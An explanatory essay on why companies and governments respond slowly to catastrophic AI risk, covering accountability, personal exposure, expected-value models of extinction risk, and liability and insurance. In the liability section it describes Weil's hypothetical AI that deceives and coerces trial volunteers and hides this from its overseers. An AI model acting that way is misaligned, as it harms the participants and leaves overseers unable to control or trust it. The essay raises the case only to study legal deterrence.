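# Why decision-makers respond slowly to AI risk: incentives and accountability

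## Who decides about AI risk, and what they have done so far

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that an AI system causes or enables mass death, vast economic loss or a lasting loss of human control. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most cited researchers. Three and a half years later, the European Union and three American states have passed binding rules relevant to this risk, but the United States Congress has not. The companies whose leaders signed the statement are building much stronger systems.

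Some explanations for this gap concern incentives. On this view, decision-makers may understand the danger well enough but still press ahead, or hold off from regulating, because they benefit from doing so, because other people would suffer most of the harm, because nobody will hold them accountable for inaction, or because acting alone would achieve little. Others think the response has been reasonable so far, or even quick compared with responses to earlier technologies.

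### Four groups of decision-makers

The leaders of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have the most direct control over AI risk. With their boards and investors, they decide how large a model to train, how long to test it, and whether to release it, keep it in-house or abandon it. In most countries, they don't need anyone else's permission to make these choices.

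Legislators can make testing or reporting compulsory and set penalties for breaking the rules. A president or prime minister can issue orders within existing law, fund a testing institute or sign an international declaration. Regulators turn statutes into detailed requirements, inspect companies and impose fines, often with help from standards bodies that write the technical specifications. Regulators have only the powers that statutes give them, and parts of a statute can go unenforced while they prepare.

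Commentators, such as columnists, podcasters, academics and investors with a large following, make no binding decisions, but they affect which dangers officials and voters take seriously. When a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek caused shares in the American chipmaker Nvidia to fall sharply in January 2025, an influential donor to Donald Trump called the model "AI's Sputnik moment". In *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, Kraus (2025) says this sense of a race with China is one reason governments lost interest in AI safety.

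### Accountability, externality and moral hazard

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which is a specific person or body such as a court, a parliament or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify their conduct to the forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, wanted a meaning narrow enough to check, because in everyday speech "accountable" often means little more than honest and open.

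A sports club might require the treasurer who looks after its members' fees to present the accounts at a yearly meeting, where members can ask about any payment, approve or reject the accounts, and vote the treasurer out. Without such a meeting, the treasurer may still pin the accounts to a noticeboard, but nobody is responsible for reading them. If presenting the accounts is optional, the treasurer will be tempted to do it only in good years. A treasurer who reads out one total and takes no questions can hide a great deal in it. If members ask questions but never vote, the matter stays unresolved. And if they reject the accounts but the same treasurer still controls the money, their fees are no safer the following year.

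Publishing information does not by itself make anyone accountable, and Bovens notes that transparency need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. The consequences of a forum's judgment can be informal, such as bad publicity or a ruined career, but they must be a real possibility. Catastrophic risk is hard to fit into this scheme because a forum judges conduct after the fact. Bovens allows that accountability also serves prevention, since people who expect questions later may behave better now. But an official who expects the harm to arrive long after leaving office, or a company that could never pay for it, has less reason to fear the judgment.

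Economists have two terms for situations in which other people bear some of the losses from a decision. An externality is a cost that an action imposes on people who did not choose it, such as factory smoke that drifts over a neighbouring town. Moral hazard is the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss, as when a driver parks a hire car carelessly because it is fully insured.

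### The record up to December 2026

The table lists the main measures and their status in early December 2026. The European dates come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated to October 2026. The starting dates for Illinois come from *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine.

| Measure | Origin | Status in December 2026 |
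|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI | President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023 | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Proposal 2021, final text July 2024 | In application since 2 August 2025, with enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses | Proposal 2021, final text July 2024 | Not yet in application; new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 |
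| California SB 53 | Signature in September 2025 | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Signature in December 2025 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signature on 6 July 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits start on 1 January 2028 |
| US federal statute on catastrophic AI risk | None | None |
| Paris Call | Declaration of 9 November 2026 | Voluntary |

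The American executive order required developers of the largest models to share safety-test results with the federal government. It rested on presidential authority alone, so the next president could end it on taking office. International meetings also moved away from safety, as Kraus documents. In 2023 the G7 countries drew up a code of conduct for AI developers that focused on risk and included tests for models that could replicate themselves. The G7's 2025 statement on AI does not contain the word "safety". Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute. In 2025 Congress considered using a federal law to override state AI laws, known as preemption, without setting federal rules in their place.

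Congress has not acted, but California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents, and Illinois was the first to demand independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard because developers of frontier models will operate in those states as well as everywhere else. That may be true of disclosure, but the laws give no federal agency any power over a model. The Illinois governor, JB Pritzker, blamed Congress's inaction on members "captive to special interests that profit from the industry having no regulation" (Springfield Business Journal). This claim about motive needs independent evidence, since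 Pritzker was signing a rival measure.

The European Union has postponed parts of its AI Act, but not the chapter on general-purpose models, which is the part most relevant to catastrophe. The European Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and the change entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The postponement covers "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants or works as a safety component in a machine, so it does not show that Europe has backed away from addressing catastrophic risk.

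The delay shows how one body's lateness becomes another's reason to wait. In May 2023 the Commission asked two European standards organisations for technical standards on high-risk AI by April 2025. They missed that date and then a second one in August 2025, and the first finished standard appeared only in October 2026. Legislators cited the missing standards and the slow creation of national authorities as grounds for relief in the amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and maintained that the level of protection would not fall. For general-purpose models, the Commission had not even requested standards by October 2026. It points companies to a code of practice, but following the code does not give them the same legal presumption of compliance as following a standard would.

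By the autumn of 2026, heads of government were talking about AI risk again. Leaders from more than twenty countries called on 21 September for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems, but France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. Seven weeks later, President Macron hosted the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The list stayed open, and a day later Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, with Japan's Sakana AI no longer included. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not join, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign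 Macron's Paris Call* (2026), although the US Treasury Secretary took part in the discussion.

In Bovens's terms, the developers are identifiable actors who promise an account: they will disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and build in ways to shut a model down. They will support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which leaves room to decline. The signatories also commit to standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, but in most of these countries no authority yet has such a role for frontier models. The declaration sets no penalty for breaking these promises. Governments "recognize the need" for laws that settle who answers for large-scale damage, but do not undertake to pass any. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks means of enforcement. Embarrassment counts as a consequence in Bovens's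 sense, so the declaration has some force, but a company can decide that a product launch is worth the embarrassment.

### What experts expect, and whom they hold responsible

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough measure of the gap between this record and expert concern. The study recruited 272 specialists from 37 countries for a Delphi survey, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed them all. Participants rated those of 24 risks that fell within their expertise. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths,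 more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democratic norms.

Participants estimated the chance of a catastrophic outcome from each of 24 risks under two scenarios. If companies and governments added no new AI-specific safeguards, the panel's average estimate was at least 10% for 18 of the risks. If they made practical, cost-effective efforts, it was still above 10% for five. The estimate for dangerous capabilities, meaning abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm, fell from 21.5% to 12%. The estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell from 21% to 12%, and the estimate for the concentration of power fell from 18% to 11%. With these efforts, the estimate was 12% for environmental harm and 11% for inequality and unemployment, and none of the 24 was below 5%. Saeri and colleagues point out that many risk management frameworks would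 treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable.

The panel also rated, on a five-point scale, how vulnerable different groups are to each risk and how responsible they are for addressing it. Users and members of the public scored 4 or 5 for vulnerability on nearly every risk, but the public scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose models, governments, regulators and standards bodies scored 4 or 5 for responsibility. Saeri and colleagues call this mismatch a form of moral hazard. Strictly, it is an externality, and it becomes moral hazard only if developers take more risk because of it, which a survey of opinion cannot establish.

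The percentages are probably too high. Some participants nominated themselves, all of them work on AI risk, and earlier research found that specialists give extreme events higher odds than forecasters with good track records do. Forecasting tournaments that used a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but the thresholds are too different for a close comparison. The survey's $100 billion threshold is also low for the word "catastrophic", since Hurricane Katrina did more damage. And the survey left "cost-effective efforts" undefined, so each participant imagined a different set of measures. The comparison between the two scenarios is more credible, because the same people with the same biases answered both. They thought cost-effective efforts would nearly halve the chance of the worst outcomes from dangerous capabilities and from weapons.

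### Slow compared with what?

The response has been slow compared with the technology. The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared nineteen months later, during negotiations, and legislators had to add a chapter on general-purpose models. The last of the high-risk rules will apply more than seven years after the proposal. But no legislature revises its laws at the pace of software, so this delay is little evidence of anyone's motives.

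The response to AI looks quick compared with the response to aircraft and cars. The Wright brothers flew in 1903, and Congress first regulated civil aviation in 1926. Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, and the first general federal law on vehicle safety came in 1966. California's AI law took effect a little over three years after ChatGPT's release. This comparison makes AI policy look somewhat better than it is, because the 1926 act required pilot licences and aircraft inspections, whereas California's law mostly requires disclosure.

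Legislatures can also move faster than usual. Varona (2026), in *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*, reported that the Illinois House passed its bill unanimously in late May 2026. The governor signed it about six weeks later. The EU took more than three years to bring the AI Act into force but eight months to postpone part of it. These were easy cases because Illinois had two earlier state laws to copy and a postponement requires little of anyone. Still, they suggest that procedure alone does not determine how fast legislatures act.

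For catastrophic risk, the most important comparison is between when rules take effect and when the harm would occur, since even a quickly passed rule is useless if it arrives after an irreversible disaster. This comparison is also the hardest to make. If the Delphi panel is roughly right about the five years to September 2030, nearly half of that period will be over when the Illinois audits begin. If the danger is decades away, or a hundred times less likely, the same timetable could be early. Some critics already think Europe has asked for too much. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticizes the AI Act for overregulation and the postponement for delaying the rules without fixing them. Anyone who calls governments slow in this sense is predicting when the harm will come, and disagreements about the pace of regulation are often disagreements about that prediction.

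## Personal exposure: when those who decide do not bear the losses

People tend to take more care when they will share in the damage. Having "skin in the game" means being personally exposed to the losses that one's own decision or advice may cause. *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events* (Taleb and Sandis, 2013) argues for a moral rule that anyone whose actions might harm others should have to bear some of the damage. It cites the code of Hammurabi, about 3,800 years old, under which a builder was put to death if a house he had built collapsed and killed its owner. A builder always knows more about the house than the inspector does, and the foundations are the easiest place to save money unnoticed. Because the builder can judge the foundations, the penalty works even if nobody else can.

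### How a good record can hide a ruinous risk

The argument applies above all to "tail" events, losses so rare that years of results may contain no sign of them. Taleb and Sandis model an agent who takes a share of the profit in every good period, pays nothing back in a bad one, and loses the job after the first serious loss. If F is the chance of a good period, the agent can expect F/(1 − F) good periods before the end. Expected pay is therefore roughly:

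agent's share × average profit in a good period × F/(1 − F)

This formula does not include the size of the eventual loss. The agent can therefore earn more by making bad periods rarer, even if the losses in those periods grow so large that the venture loses money on average.

Suppose a fund manager keeps 10% of profits. A sound strategy earns $10 million in 80% of years and loses $10 million in the other 20%, for an average gain of $6 million a year. A ruinous strategy earns $10 million in 99% of years and loses $2 billion in the remaining 1%, for an average loss of about $10 million a year. Before the first loss, the manager can expect to earn $4 million from the sound strategy and $99 million from the ruinous one. About three-quarters of managers who followed the ruinous strategy for thirty years would never have a losing year. Success also attracts more investment, so the most money may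 be at stake when the loss comes. Taleb and Sandis give the example of IndyMac, an American mortgage lender whose risks kept growing until it failed in the subprime crisis.

Frontier developers are in a partly similar position. Each release that goes well brings in revenue, and a long run of safe releases does little to rule out a 1% chance of disaster. But their founders and staff often own large stakes in the company, and Taleb and Sandis count a damaged reputation as exposure too. If there were a catastrophe and the economy survived, these people could lose most of what they have, though their loss would be far smaller than the harm to everyone else.

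Personal exposure also removes people who take bad risks. A reckless driver eventually crashes and stops endangering others, and a bad forecaster who bets their own money goes broke. But this works only when the rest of the system survives the failures, so it cannot remove a reckless developer before a one-time catastrophe.

Taleb and Sandis call their rule necessary but perhaps not sufficient. They mention in a footnote research on overconfident chief executives who tie too much of their own wealth to their companies and take more risk as a result. Sharing a danger does little to restrain someone who sincerely underrates it. This may be the more relevant case for AI, where a company head can believe that the technology is dangerous but that their own company will handle it safely.

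### Yudkowsky's three causes of failure

Capable people can produce terrible results for other reasons as well. In the 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer best known for warning about AI, sorts the causes into three groups:

- The people who decide would gain little, or would lose, by doing what helps someone else.
- Decision-makers cannot learn what they need to know, because the people who know it have no way to show that they deserve trust.
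- A system is stuck in a bad equilibrium, where each person's best move, given what everyone else is doing, keeps a bad arrangement going.

The book's main example is babies who must be fed through a vein because their bowels are too short to digest food. For decades the American formula took all its fat from soybean oil, and many of the babies suffered liver damage. In a trial that Yudkowsky cites from a popular health book, 4 of the 42 babies who received fish oil died or needed a liver transplant, compared with 18 of the 49 who received soybean oil. Yet in 2012 only one American hospital could supply a better formula, and selling it across state lines was illegal. In 2016 doctors still needed a special permit to use the fish-oil product.

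Nobody wanted this outcome, but a researcher who ran a large confirming study would have won little credit, because leading journals prefer new discoveries. Young scientists could not ignore those journals, because universities hire based on publications in them. A doctor who raised the alarm was competing with many others, and the public had no easy way to tell which warnings were sound. Warnings about AI meet the same distrust. A company head who talks about extinction may be sincere or may be advertising the product's power, and legislators cannot easily tell which.

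The scheme is so broad that almost any failure will match one of its three groups, so it is more useful as a checklist than as a theory that evidence could refute. Yudkowsky admits that the sorting is somewhat arbitrary, and he fits cognitive bias in only by treating it as a kind of information problem.

### The Bank of Japan dispute

The book also describes a case that supposedly proved its author right. In the first chapter, *Inadequacy and modesty*, Yudkowsky argues that the Bank of Japan cost the country trillions of dollars in real growth by creating too little money, and that an amateur who read the right economics blogs could see the mistake. In 2013 a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, began creating money on a huge scale. According to the book, the economy, which had been shrinking, immediately grew by 2.3%.

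In *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, Barnett (2023) compared this account with official data. Japan's real output had not been falling before 2013, apart from the slump during the global financial crisis. It grew by about 2.0% that year, and Barnett could see no clear change in the trend after Kuroda's arrival. There was also no substantial, sustained inflation until at least 2022, although the Bank was aiming for 2%. Barnett objected that Yudkowsky had used the episode as a leading example of an outsider knowing better than the experts, when the data did not support it. Barnett did not think that creating more money had been a mistake.

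Scott Sumner, the economist whose blog Yudkowsky had relied on, replied that Barnett had shown only that Yudkowsky might be wrong. Sumner still believed the policy had helped, citing rising share prices and low unemployment. He noted that slower growth in the working-age population was holding output back. But he thought "trillions of dollars" was too high. Other readers argued that the bolder policy remained untested because the Bank had never produced the inflation it wanted. Some added that a faulty example does not refute a general argument about incentives.

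Later evidence puts the truth somewhere between the two. According to Kihara (2024), *BOJ bids final farewell to Kuroda's radical policy experiment*, the Bank's own review found that the stimulus had raised the level of output by 1.3% to 1.8% on average, and inflation by 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points. For an economy of roughly $5 trillion, the extra output is worth $65 billion to $90 billion a year, or $650 billion to $900 billion over a decade. In *Japan's Economy and Monetary Policy*, the Bank's deputy governor, Himino (2025), similarly concluded that the economy recovered and deflation ended, but the Bank missed its target. Although a central bank is not a neutral judge of its own record, Yudkowsky was probably right about the direction of the error and wrong about its size and about how clearly events had confirmed it. Weak incentives are a reason to doubt experts, but they cannot show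 that the experts are mistaken. Likewise, the incentives of AI companies are not enough to show that their safety judgments are wrong.

### When the decision-maker would die too

Human extinction seems to be the one case in which everyone would bear the loss. A company head who caused it would die with everyone else, as would the officials who allowed it. If personal exposure were all that mattered, these people should already be careful enough.

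Decision-makers who would themselves die in an AI catastrophe may still have a selfish reason to risk one. Suppose someone stands to gain $100 million from building a dangerous system and values their own life at $1 billion. If the system has a probability p of killing everyone, their personal expected loss is p × $1 billion, which is less than $100 million whenever p is below 10%. A purely selfish person would therefore build the system at any risk below 10%. At a 1% risk, for example, the expected loss is $10 million and the gain is $100 million.

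If everyone else is counted and each life is valued at only $1 million, eight billion lives come to $8,000 trillion. A 1% chance of losing them is an expected loss of $80 trillion, or 800,000 times the decision-maker's gain. If nobody else benefited from the system, the gamble would be worth taking only at a risk below about 1 in 80 million. At risks between that figure and 1 in 10, a decision-maker with full personal exposure would still be willing to take a gamble that is terrible for everyone else.

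Under these assumptions, safety research could even increase the danger to the world. A selfish developer who faced a 12% risk would stop. If a new technique cut the risk to 8%, the developer would go ahead, and the danger to the world would rise from zero to 8%. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* similarly concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than humanity should, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce the overall risk.

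The result depends heavily on how selfish the decision-maker is. Suppose they value each stranger's life at one-millionth of their own, or $1,000. Counting the other eight billion people then adds $8 trillion to the decision-maker's personal cost of extinction, and the highest risk they would accept falls from 10% to about 1 in 80,000. Most people value their own children's lives far more than they value strangers' lives in this example. The calculation also assumes that concern for strangers keeps growing with their number, which is less clear.

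The prices put on lives are also artificial. Economists estimate the value of a life from what people will pay, or accept in wages, for small changes in their risk of death. These figures become unreliable as the risk grows, since someone who wants $10,000 to accept a 1-in-1,000 risk of death would not agree to die for $10 million. Willingness to pay also rises with income, so poor people's lives would count for less unless the same value were used for everyone. And adding up eight billion separate deaths leaves out any harm in there being no future generations. But the gap between private and public loss comes mainly from the number of people involved, so a different price per life would not close it.

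The calculation also assumes that everyone else gets no benefit in return for the risk. At $1 million per life, a 1% chance of death costs each person $10,000. The gamble would pass this test if advanced AI brought everyone benefits worth more than that.

### Risking death for a longer life

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how large a one-time risk of extinction a society should accept in exchange for AI's potential benefits. In his model, AI either kills everyone at once or raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year. He also considers a "singularity", in which consumption immediately becomes infinite. Under the model, society should go ahead with AI if the chance of survival, multiplied by welfare with AI, is greater than welfare without it.

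The highest risk of extinction worth accepting, shown in the table, depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists describe this with a number called gamma. At a gamma of about 1, each doubling of income is worth about as much as the last. At 2 or 3, the benefits of wealth approach an upper limit.

| Gamma | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity | Singularity, death rate halved |
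|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

With a gamma of 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, because people who already live comfortably gain little from more money. Longer life can justify a larger risk because it offsets death directly. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year on top of a 1% yearly death rate, which makes a life worth 1/0.02, or 50 years. Halving the death rate raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67 years. A 25% risk of losing everything would cancel that gain exactly, which accounts for most of the figures in the "death rate halved" columns.

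The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose earlier work helped make extinction from AI a subject of academic study, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition (*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, 2026). The average person has about 40 years left. If AI-driven medicine kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching now would then lengthen the average life as long as the risk that everyone dies is below 97%, because even a 3% chance of living 1,400 years averages out to 42 years.

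Taken literally, Bostrom's model implies that someone with 40 years left should accept a 96% chance of immediate death. Bostrom concedes that few people would risk their lives on a coin flip to double their remaining years, and other versions of the model give later years less value and allow for delay. When waiting makes AI safer, the best delay is usually a few years at most, although it can be longer if the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. In many cases Bostrom favours developing the capability quickly, then pausing briefly before full deployment so that researchers can study the actual system.

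In these models, people who face the same catastrophe can also disagree about whether to delay AI. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% today and would be 18% after a year's delay. An 80-year-old has roughly a 5% chance of dying within the year, so waiting lowers their chance of reaching the better future from 80% to about 78%. For a 20-year-old, waiting raises it to about 82%. Bostrom concludes that, other things being equal, people who are old, sick or poor should want AI sooner. Political leaders are mostly older than the people they govern, so their personal exposure may make them less patient than the public.

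Surgery is an imperfect comparison because patients accept the risk for themselves, while a developer would be accepting it for billions of people, many of whom would refuse. Bostrom also considers only people alive today and leaves future generations for later work, which removes one of the main reasons for treating extinction as worse than other deaths. Jones similarly cautions that the model treats a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to the death of 10% of the population, while many people think extinction is worse. Olle Häggström's response to Bostrom, *Full speed ahead*, is much harsher and calls support for accelerating AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reasoning he has more to gain from an early launch than a younger critic would.

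A society that accepts some AI risk may still have good reason to spend money reducing it. *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of a year's output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most of the scenarios Jones tried, it was worth spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing AI risk, even with no weight given to future generations. For the United States, that would be nearly $300 billion a year.

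The least certain assumption is how much safety the money would buy. In the central case, Jones assumes that half of the risk is avoidable and that spending a full year's national income would remove half of that avoidable part. Nobody has measured either figure, and if spending achieves little, the argument for it fails. But if Jones is even roughly right, self-interested citizens should want far more protection than any of them would buy alone. Suppose our selfish decision-maker could pay $10 million to cut the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. The personal benefit would be $1 million, so they would keep the money, even though the same cut would be worth $8 trillion to the world. This failure occurs even when everyone is exposed, because whoever pays gets only a tiny share of the benefit.

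### Does answering to others improve judgment?

If sharing the danger is not enough, requiring decision-makers to justify themselves to someone may help, but only under narrow conditions. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviewed a large body of psychological research on when accountability reduces bias, makes no difference or makes bias worse. Summing up the findings in an interview with Government Executive (2017), Philip Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgment. Accountability helps only when people expect, before they decide, to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they do not know, and when they feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

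Each condition has a plausible explanation. People who know what their audience wants can offer it, while those who don't know have to look for objections to their own reasoning. Once people have committed themselves in public, they put their effort into defending the choice.

Studies of people at work also suggest that accountability has modest and uneven effects. Professionals making a decision tend to distort new information in favour of whichever option is already ahead. INFORMS's *Accountability Keeps Decisions More Honest – Sometimes – Says Study of Two Professions* (2000) reports that accountability reduced this distortion to a limited extent among salespeople, but not among auditors. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of managers, found that accountability can lead them to favour information that is acceptable to their own group over the most accurate information. In an advertising agency,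 for instance, research staff may favour numbers because their supervisors do, while creative staff may favour personal judgment.

By these standards, much of the accountability around AI is of the wrong kind. An executive who reports to investors usually knows that they want growth. A company that has announced a launch date has a position to defend before the final safety tests are finished. An annual audit, such as Illinois will require, comes after many of the year's decisions. A review before each major training run or release would better meet Tetlock's conditions, provided it was done by respected outsiders whose opinions the company could not predict. But the experiments mostly concern everyday judgments, so they cannot show how well such a review would work when billions of dollars depend on the result.

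Banking and accounting law more directly assign duties to named people. Britain's Senior Managers Regime, in force for banks since 2016, makes one executive responsible for each main part of the business. If the bank breaks the rules in that area, regulators can fine or ban the executive for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. In 2023 they fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB, £81,620 over a failed computer migration that locked customers out of their accounts.

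The American Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, makes chief executives and finance chiefs certify their company's accounts. Wilfully certifying false accounts can bring up to twenty years in prison, but prosecutors have to prove the executive knew they were false. In 2005 a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy, the former head of the health company HealthSouth, who denied knowing about a huge accounting fraud to which five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. When liability depends on what executives knew, they can benefit from not asking questions. The British standard is harder to evade this way, because failing to ask may itself be a breach.

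It is hard to tell how much either law has changed behaviour, because each applied to nearly all the relevant companies at about the same time, leaving few similar ones for comparison. The British approach has one clear advantage for catastrophic AI risk, which is that regulators can act before anyone has died by punishing an executive for skipping a test or ignoring a warning. But the penalty would have to be severe enough to deter executives. A fine the size of Abarca's would not deter someone who expected to gain $100 million, but a ban from the industry might.

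## Liability and insurance: why companies do not pay for the largest harms

If a delivery van with worn brakes hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the delivery company for medical bills and lost wages. The prospect of paying them gives the company a reason to replace the brakes beforehand. In economic terms, liability corrects an externality by making the company that causes a harm pay for it.

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, set out the logic in a short model. A company chooses how much to spend on care, x. The more it spends, the lower the probability of an accident, p(x). If an accident would cause harm L, the best choice for society is the x that minimises:

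x + p(x) × L

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm from every accident it causes. Because it bears this cost as well as the cost of precautions, it chooses the level of care that is best for society. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care. If courts set that standard correctly, the company will meet it to avoid liability.

### When the harm is larger than the company

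A company is "judgment-proof" if its assets are too small to pay for the harm it may cause. The threat of a lawsuit then only partly deters it. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 has no more reason to avoid a $100,000 accident than a $30,000 one, since either would cost them everything they own.

Suppose an AI company has assets of $50 billion and a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm. Precautions costing $2 billion would remove the risk. Society's expected loss is $10 billion, so the precautions are worth five times what they cost. But the company can lose no more than $50 billion, so its own expected loss is at most $0.5 billion. On average, it is at least $1.5 billion better off without the precautions. A company acting in its own interest would pay for them only if it had more than $200 billion to lose.

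Some frontier developers could pay a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers will cover for one company. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) concluded from mid-2025 figures that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay that much, while many start-ups would go bankrupt. OpenAI and Anthropic might survive if their investors put in more money. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI insurance.

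Trout cites strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect from studies of environmental accidents, but concludes that other problems matter more in AI, including the race for market share and founders' overconfidence. That is plausible for a $20 billion accident, but the $20 billion figure is a limit on insurance, not an estimate of how bad a catastrophe could be. If the harm were $1 trillion, a company with $500 billion of assets would have an expected loss of $5 billion, so it would pay for the $2 billion precautions in the example. It would still refuse precautions costing $6 billion, although they would save society $10 billion.

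A company's incentive to take precautions also depends on the legal rule. Suppose a cheaper measure costs the $50 billion company $0.4 billion and halves the risk, from 1% to 0.5%. Under strict liability, the measure cuts the company's expected loss by only $0.25 billion, so it is not worth buying. Under negligence, a company that adopts the measure owes nothing even if an accident happens. The measure therefore removes the full $0.5 billion expected loss and is worth buying. Shavell showed that negligence has this advantage more generally, but the advantage depends on courts knowing which measures are reasonable. In practice, Trout notes, courts tend to compare a company with the rest of its industry, and AI developers have few settled safety practices.

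### When nobody can sue or prove the cause

A company's expected payment also depends on whether victims can win in court. Roughly, it is:

chance of harm × chance that victims win × amount the company would have to pay

A company would pay no damages for a large enough catastrophe, because no relatives would be left alive to sue or no working courts would be left to enforce a judgment. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes where compensation would not be feasible.

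After smaller disasters, it can be hard to prove who is responsible. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) gives the example of a firm in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an American company's open model. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice, a patient may have a fairly clear claim against the local firm, but the law has not settled whether the American company is also responsible. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) points out that when criminals use AI to write malware, the victim may never learn that AI played a part. If victims had only a one-in-five chance of winning, the $50 billion company's expected loss would fall from $0.5 billion to $0.1 billion.

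A company can contribute to a harm too indirectly for a court to hold it liable. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, imagines that Meta publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, OpenAI rushes out a system to stay ahead, and that system causes harm. Meta would have contributed to the harm but could not plausibly be held liable.

Contracts and statutes can limit how much a company pays. OpenAI's standard business terms cap what it owes a customer at the fees that customer paid in the previous twelve months, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Courts threw out similar disclaimers for physical products in the twentieth century, but *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* notes that they remain valid for software. These contracts bind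 only customers, so they give companies little protection against claims from bystanders.

Fines can also be small. California's SB 53 limits them to $1 million, even for an incident that kills more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A fine of that size would have little effect on a company with $50 billion, though victims can still sue for damages.

### Charging for near misses

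Weil proposes using punitive damages to make companies pay before a catastrophe happens. Courts sometimes award these damages, which exceed the victim's losses, to punish especially bad conduct. Weil would extend them to cases where an AI system causes a small harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused an enormous one.

Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system struggles to find volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its human overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 in harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% risk of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, which is divided among the participants, so each receives an extra $20 million. A large company could pay these damages, but no company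 could pay for the catastrophe itself.

A company deciding whether to deploy the system would expect to pay the full $2 billion only if a near miss and a successful lawsuit were certain to follow. If the chance of both were one in ten, it would expect to pay $200 million for creating a $2 billion risk. Raising the award tenfold would restore the incentive, but a $20 billion award would bankrupt many start-ups, and the judgment-proof problem would return.

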